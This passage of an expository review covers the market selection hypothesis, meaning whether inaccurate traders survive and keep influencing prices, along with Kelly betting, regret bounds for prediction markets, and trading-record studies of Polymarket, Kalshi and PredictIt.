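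In one of their examples, relative risk aversion rises with consumption, and above one unit of consumption each extra unit lowers log marginal utility by the same amount. As in any complete market, disagreement makes the two traders' marginal utilities diverge. But here the log of their ratio equals the gap in consumption, measured in units, and that gap grows only linearly while the economy grows exponentially. Suppose one trader correctly puts the probability of an event at 0.6 and the other puts it at 0.8, they start with equal consumption, and total resources begin at 10 units and grow by 2% a round. The gap widens by about 0.105 units a round. The inaccurate trader's share of consumption falls to about 40% after 50 rounds, then recovers to 48% after 200 and approaches one half, and this trader continues to affect prices.

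Kogan and colleagues describe constant relative risk aversion, the usual assumption in this literature, as a "knife-edge case". They consider an economy with a steady average growth rate and a trader who always misjudges that rate by the same amount. If relative risk aversion is (1 + c)^α at consumption c, this trader vanishes when α is zero (the constant case) or negative, and survives when α is even slightly positive (they consider values up to 1).

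### Influence without wealth

Traders can influence prices with very little wealth, though most participants in the debate had assumed otherwise. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) gives a simple example. A stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1, with low dividends less likely than high ones. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the stock costs half as much as a bond that pays one unit for certain. Now add a trader who buys nearly all of the payoff in states where the dividend is below 0.001, which together have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and about 0.001 units in every other state. The trader needs only about 0.3% of the market's wealth to do this, but the price of the stock falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

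Everyone else values consumption in the worst states extremely highly, and the small trader makes it even scarcer by buying most of the little there is. A bond pays in those states and the stock pays almost nothing, so the stock's price falls sharply relative to the bond's.

A persistent pessimist has a similar effect. In a 400-period simulation by Kogan and colleagues, a pessimist with logarithmic utility has lost almost everything by period 150. But the stock's expected return per unit of risk is still about 0.45 in most states, three times what it would be without the pessimist. This result also undermines the 1991 argument for noise traders, which relies on the assumption that they stop affecting prices once they become poor.

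Traders in the 2004 model consume only at the end, so they don't choose how much to save. As in Blume and Easley's 1992 paper, a trader with correct beliefs can then lose by being too cautious. With expected dividend growth of 12%, volatility of 18% and relative risk aversion of 5, a trader whose estimate of the growth rate is between 12% and about 38% drives out one who knows the true rate. The stock's price ends up as high as if everyone shared the optimist's belief. Kogan and colleagues found in 2009 that when traders also consume along the way, those who vanish can have a lasting influence on state prices only if relative risk aversion is unbounded.

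Traders can also survive without influencing prices. Scott Condie showed this in 2008 for cautious traders, who dislike unknown odds and judge each portfolio by the worst of the beliefs they consider possible. If total resources are constant, a cautious trader can hold a safe portfolio forever while a trader with correct beliefs sets the prices. But if total resources fluctuate and the truth lies well inside the cautious trader's set of beliefs, the trader with correct beliefs is rewarded for bearing that risk, and the cautious trader's share of wealth falls toward zero.

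### Luck, newcomers and private information

Everything so far assumes a finite number of traders with different beliefs. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) drops that assumption but keeps markets complete and total resources bounded. An urn starts with one red and one white ball. Each round, someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see what is in the urn, so they always know the true odds. Each unskilled trader believes in a fixed probability of red, and together their beliefs cover every number between 0 and 1.

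The fraction of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever that value is, some unskilled traders have believed in almost exactly that number from the start. The average probability that the unskilled group gives to any sequence of draws equals the skilled traders' probability, so neither group forecasts better overall. Which group survives therefore depends on how much each saves. Each unskilled trader thinks that prices are wrong and expects to profit from them. If relative risk aversion is below 1, this makes the unskilled group save more than the skilled traders, whose share of consumption falls toward zero. For example, if relative risk aversion is one half, the two groups start with equal consumption, and about half of the first 10,000 draws are red, the skilled group then consumes about 2% as much as the unskilled group.

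Prices still become accurate. After 10,000 draws, one more ball hardly changes the odds, so the lucky traders' fixed belief is almost the same as the true probability. Massari concludes that prices can become efficient even when everyone who understood the urn has lost their wealth. The result needs infinitely many beliefs, like the argument of De Long and colleagues. With finitely many, no unskilled trader would be exactly right and the skilled traders would eventually win, though a large enough population could behave like Massari's for a long time.

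A more ordinary reason inaccurate traders persist is that new ones keep arriving. The theorems follow a fixed group of traders forever, but real traders retire and are replaced, so selection acts on each person for only one career. Someone who believes a probability is 0.61 when it is 0.6, and makes one Kelly-sized bet a month for forty years, can expect to end up only about 10% behind an equally patient trader who knows the truth. Someone who believes it is 0.8 would lose practically everything within a few years. A market with a steady supply of newcomers should therefore remove large errors much more thoroughly than small ones, and prices will keep reflecting the newcomers' errors in proportion to their money. Dutta and Radner reached a similar conclusion about firms. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically none of the firms that survive in the long run maximise profits.

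Private information complicates selection because traders who know that others are better informed try to learn from prices. If prices reveal all private information, having it gives a trader no advantage, so the market cannot select for it. In 2003 George Mailath and Alvaro Sandroni studied traders with logarithmic utility who receive signals of different quality, in a market where noise traders keep prices from fully revealing those signals. The better-informed traders drive out the less informed under some conditions, but the outcome depends on the amount of noise as well as the quality of the signals. Emanuela Sciubba found in 2005 that uninformed traders survive when informed traders have to pay for their information. In 2008 Blume and Easley called Mailath and Sandroni's "very elaborate example" the state of the art, and thought there was little more to say about selection with private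 information.

### Separating risk from saving

Recursive preferences separate a trader's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time, which can let overconfident traders win even in complete markets.

In the earlier example, the correct trader and the overconfident trader both had a relative risk aversion of 2. With standard utility, the overconfident trader's portfolio grew faster, but that trader fell behind by saving too little. The result reverses if both traders keep the same risk aversion but are more willing to postpone consumption, so that a 1% rise in the return on saving raises planned consumption growth by 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The overconfident trader then saves 94.4% of wealth each round, while the correct trader saves 93.1%. Because the overconfident trader now has both the higher saving rate and the faster-growing portfolio, their log wealth grows 0.0195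 a round faster than the correct trader's.

In a 2020 paper, Jaroslav Borovička analyzed such preferences in complete markets where the traders' own demand sets prices. Depending on the preferences, either the accurate or the inaccurate trader may win, or both may survive. Both can survive because when one trader becomes poor, prices mostly reflect the other's beliefs and look like bargains to the poor trader, who saves more and recovers if willing enough to postpone consumption. When both survive, prices keep moving with the distribution of wealth and never settle at levels that reflect only the accurate belief.

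### Do biased people save too much?

In several of these counterexamples, inaccurate traders survive because they save more than accurate ones. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested in the laboratory whether people with biased beliefs really do save more. Their subjects divided wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks one, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door that has nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3, but most people think the chance is 1/2.

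A Kelly trader who makes this mistake, believing a probability is 1/2 when it is 2/3, falls behind a correct one by 0.057 a round in log wealth, and would have to save about 6% more each round to keep up. Most subjects in Kendall and Oprea's main treatment had severely biased beliefs, and they consistently consumed too much instead of saving more. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. The biased subjects therefore lost wealth through both their beliefs and their consumption, which strongly supports the market selection hypothesis, at least for this puzzle.

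*Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?* (2004) reports an earlier experiment with the same puzzle. When every subject in a group made the error, market prices contained it too, but competition between two unbiased subjects was enough to remove it. In that case, prices became accurate without the biased subjects first having to lose their wealth.

Other mistakes may be harder to remove. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2022), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, ran betting markets, auctions and committees with 15 classic tasks that tend to produce biased answers. Some errors shrank a great deal because people who were wrong chose to participate less, while others did not shrink at all. Much of the difference depended on whether the people who were more confident were also more likely to be right.

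## Prediction markets in theory and in trading records, 2012 to 2026

Prediction markets resemble the economies in these theorems more closely than stock markets do. Their contracts are Arrow securities that pay $1, and most resolve within weeks or months, so researchers can score both the prices and the traders.

### A bound on the price's errors

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, compared the market price's forecasts with those of the best trader, without assuming anything about how outcomes arise. They scored forecasts by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it doesn't.

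When all traders are Kelly traders, the earlier rule for updating wealth shares gives, over many rounds,

final share / initial share = product of the trader's probabilities / product of the prices,

where each product runs over the outcomes that actually happened. Taking logarithms gives

log(final share / initial share) = price's total log loss − trader's total log loss.

A trader's final share of the wealth is at most 1, so the price's total loss exceeds the trader's by at most log(1/initial share). For a trader who starts with 1% of the wealth, the limit is 4.6, however many rounds the market runs. Since this holds for every trader, it limits the market's regret, which is the price's total loss minus that of the best single trader. The limit holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

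A price can have a small regret without being close to the truth. In the earlier market with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, regret never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the loss from the final price of 0.8 is 0.105 higher per round than the loss from the correct forecast of 0.6. The bound is also weaker when a poor forecaster suddenly becomes a good one. If that trader's share has fallen to a millionth, the price's total loss from then on can exceed the trader's by up to 13.8.

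A more accurate trader may need a long time to overtake a rival. Suppose a Kelly trader who correctly believes 0.6 starts with 1% of the wealth, and a rival who believes 0.55 has the rest. The correct trader's log wealth gains only 0.0051 a round on the rival's, so catching up takes about 900 rounds on average. After 450 rounds, the correct trader typically has about 9% of the wealth, and the price is still below 0.555. Because of luck, the correct trader needs about 2,500 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Against a rival who believed 0.3, catching up would take about 24 rounds. Selection is slow when the price is nearly right, so the delay adds little to the total loss.

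Accurate forecasters can take far longer to pull ahead in stock markets. Hongjun Yan estimated in 2008 that an investor with moderately wrong beliefs could take hundreds of years to lose half of their wealth share. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. If yearly volatility is 16%, a Kelly investor who misjudges the market's yearly return by one percentage point falls behind one who judges it correctly at a rate of 0.01²/(2 × 0.16²), or about 0.002 a year in log wealth. If both start with the same wealth, the first investor takes about 350 years to fall to half the wealth of the second.

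### Small stakes and learning from prices

Many professional gamblers consider full Kelly stakes too risky and bet a fixed fraction c of them. At a price q, a Kelly trader who believes p > q stakes (p − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that multiplying this by c gives exactly the stake of a Kelly trader who believes

cp + (1 − c)q.

A fractional Kelly trader, who stakes a fraction c of the full Kelly bet, bets like a full Kelly trader whose belief has moved part of the way towards the market price. If traders use different fractions, the price is an average of their original beliefs weighted by wealth times c, so confident traders, who use a larger c, have more influence on the price.

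This explains why inaccurate traders can survive in the market that Kets and colleagues studied. Suppose the 0.3 trader is nearly ruined, so the price is close to 0.8. This trader now acts on a belief of about 0.8 − 0.5c, while the rival acts on 0.8. If c is 1, the rival is more accurate and takes the rest of the 0.3 trader's wealth. If c is one half, the 0.3 trader acts on 0.55, much closer to the true 0.6, and their wealth grows by about 10% a round. They recover whenever c is below about 0.85, where the belief they act on is as far from 0.6 in relative entropy as 0.8 is. The 0.8 trader recovers from near ruin at any c.

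Kets and colleagues simulated this market in runs of 100,000 rounds. With c at 0.01, the average price matched the true probability of 0.6, and the traders' average wealth shares were about 0.4 and 0.6. They conjectured that when the true probability lies between the two traders' beliefs, the average price approaches it as c approaches zero. They proved that when it lies outside that range, the trader whose belief is closer to it ends up with all the wealth.

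The reason for the conjecture is that when the price is too high, traders betting against the event have an edge, and their winnings lower the price. When the price is too low, the opposite happens. Halving c halves both this correction and the random changes in wealth. But the correction accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds, and the random changes only in proportion to its square root, so smaller stakes keep the price closer to the true probability. Giulio Bottazzi and Daniele Giachini showed in 2019 that for a given c, the average price generally does not equal the true probability, but when more than one trader survives, it is closer in relative entropy than any single trader's belief.

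Small stakes weaken the regret bound, however. If everyone uses the same c, the derivation above limits regret to log(1/initial share)/c. For a trader who starts with a 1% share, the limit is 4.6 at full Kelly stakes, 23 at c = 0.2 and 460 at c = 0.01. The price also keeps moving when stakes are small. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with c at 0.2, the price behaved like a running frequency that discounted old results by 4% a round, so a result 17 rounds old counted about half as much as the latest. With full Kelly traders, the price settled down along with the overall frequency.

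A trader might bet closer to the market price out of caution or because they think other people know something. In a market without saving decisions, both motives produce the same bets. In Sandroni's setting, they have different effects. Caution alone would not keep an inaccurate trader from being driven out of the market, but learning from prices can, because it changes the trader's belief. Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari showed in 2020 that if traders keep mixing their own beliefs with market prices, the price can become more accurate than the most accurate of them.

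Traders have good reason to defer to the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest called ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants. But if everybody deferred completely to the price, nobody would bet. They suggest that each trader learn c from experience, by treating themselves and the market as two forecasters who start with equal weight. A trader who does this can lose at most half of their wealth, by the regret bound.

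### Accuracy, profit and wealth

In the theory, accurate traders become rich because they reinvest their winnings in sensible proportions. Real trading records mostly show profits, which are not the same as the wealth built by reinvesting them.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price can profit with fixed stakes but lose nearly everything by reinvesting. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs $0.50, the event's true probability is 0.6, and a forecaster believes it is 0.75. If they buy 25 contracts each round, they pay $12.50 for an expected payout of $15, and make $2.50 a round on average. If they instead follow the Kelly rule, they stake half of their wealth each round, so their log wealth falls by 0.034 a round on average and they eventually lose nearly all of it.

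Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out when better forecasts bring profits. The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), gives a simple case. If a forecaster with belief p buys p − q contracts at price q, or bets the other way when this is negative, then

2 × profit = price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score + (p − q)².

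Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster who scores better than the price makes money. The last term is never negative, so some forecasters who score worse than the price make money too. Gu and colleagues prove that a suitable betting rule exists for every proper scoring rule (one that rewards people for stating their true beliefs) if the market is liquid enough. Across thousands of forecasts by AI models, only their kind of strategy reliably turned accuracy into profit. An accurate forecaster who bets by some other rule may therefore lose money.

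### Who makes money on Polymarket

Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume, records its trades on a public blockchain. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors used these records to look for skill in 1.72 million accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their test. They kept each account's events, bet sizes, prices and timing the same, but chose at random, for each event, whether to reverse the direction of all the account's bets. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account a skilled winner if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulated profits.

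The study classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. That figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, since about 5% of accounts with no skill would pass such a test by luck. There is better evidence from a random split of the events into two sets, where 44% of the accounts that passed on one set also passed on the other, compared with about 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers. Because the split was random, this shows consistency across events rather than from one year to the next.

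| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of total gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners and market makers | Under 3.5% | Over 30% |
| Lucky winners | 29% | About 69% |
| Losers | About 67% | None |

Most of the money therefore went to accounts that the test could not distinguish from lucky ones. Some of these accounts may have been well informed. For example, three accounts bet on the removal of Venezuela's president shortly before the American operation of January 2026. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors note that these count as lucky because the test cannot detect skill from a single bet.

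Skilled accounts still had a large effect on prices. Gómez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts generate most price discovery and react to news as it arrives. Other people do most of the trading, and the skilled minority profits from their losses. This fits Cootner's idea that money moves from worse forecasters to better ones, but skilled traders can move prices by betting on news without first spending years accumulating wealth. Nechepurenko adds that the skill could be anything from reading basketball injury reports quickly to having inside information, since the test pools every kind of market.

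*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% earned 76.5% of the profits. *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), a discussion with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review, reports that about 40% of users had made a profit and that the top 0.1% of traders made roughly half of all gains.

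Skill could produce such concentration, but so could a few people making very large bets, even if every bet were fair. Akey and colleagues find that monthly performance persists only modestly, and that this may reflect which traders remain in the sample. They find a clearer difference in how people trade. Successful traders post limit orders, which offer to trade at a stated price and wait for someone to accept, while unsuccessful traders use market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

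Execution mattered even more in Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 study of 222 million trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Automated traders typically entered more than eight days before a contract resolved, compared with about three days for ordinary traders. Earlier entry accounted for roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* gives the definition of an automated trader as an account with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, so the group could include some very active human traders.

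Della Vedova concludes that execution, not forecasting, determines profits. This is weaker evidence against the market selection hypothesis than it seems, because the share of bets won is a poor measure of accurate beliefs. Someone who buys at $0.40 when the true probability is 0.5 wins only half of their bets but earns 25% on average. Someone who buys at $0.90 when the true probability is 0.88 wins far more often but loses money on average. Buying at $0.50 before the price rises to $0.85 may also require a more accurate forecast than the market price at the time. Income from limit orders is the part of execution unrelated to beliefs. The models above cannot include it, because everyone in them trades at the same price.

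None of these measures tracks the growth of a trader's wealth share. A profit of $1 million on $50 million of bets ranks far above turning $100 into $10,000, although the second trader's wealth grew much faster. Traders also withdraw winnings to spend, and losers can deposit more from their salaries. New money is also entering quickly from outside. Gómez-Cram cites reports that the sector's trading volume grew 130-fold from 2024 to 2025. If the money in the market grew at anything like that rate, a trader who doubled their wealth during the year would have ended it with a much smaller share.

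### Kalshi and the $850 cap

Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, gave researchers anonymised records of its election markets from October 4 to November 5, 2024. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) grouped the traders by how often they traded. The last two columns cover only the two main presidential contracts.

| Trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Profit per dollar traded | Win rate implied by prices paid | Actual win rate |
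|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 51.0% | 55.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

Only the most active group, which did most of the trading, made money overall. This seems to fit the market selection hypothesis only superficially. These traders won slightly less often than the prices they paid implied, so they do not appear to have known more about the election than the market did. Traders who made 2 to 10 trades won more often than their prices implied but lost money overall. Win rate and profit can differ because the win rate counts every purchase equally, while profit depends on bet sizes, fees, sales and all the other election contracts.

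Crane and Strumpf do not treat the rise in returns as proof of skill. Users who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost, and Crane and Strumpf estimate that the side people took explains about half of the differences in returns. Traders whose first bet went badly may also have quit, while those who did well had more money to continue. This is a form of selection, but over one month and one election it can hardly separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

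The records give better evidence about influence. Casual traders from more Republican areas bet more on Republicans. Once they weighted traders by dollars, Crane and Strumpf found no such pattern among those with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of volume. Little of the money bet therefore reflected casual traders' political leanings.

PredictIt, a smaller exchange, limits each trader to $850 per contract. A trader who turns $850 into $8,500 can spread the money over more contracts but still cannot stake more than $850 on any one of them. Winning traders therefore cannot gain more weight in any single contract, which blocks the mechanism behind the market selection hypothesis. Crane and Strumpf found that traders' politics showed more clearly in PredictIt's 2016 presidential market. In a sample of only 239 people, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Donald Trump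 and registered Democrats placed 36%.

In the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt's Brier score for the national race was 0.219, worse than Kalshi's 0.185 and Polymarket's 0.166 but better than those of three poll-based models, which ranged from 0.241 to 0.252. Crane and Strumpf see this as a sign that the cap keeps profit-seeking traders from setting the price. But all these scores depend on one outcome. Trump won, so Polymarket, which gave him an average chance of 59.5%, scored better than PredictIt, which gave him 53%. According to PredictStreet's *The Liquidity Paradox* (2026), *Prediction Markets?*, a Vanderbilt University study led by Joshua Clinton, found that PredictIt was more accurate than Polymarket in 2024, despite the cap.
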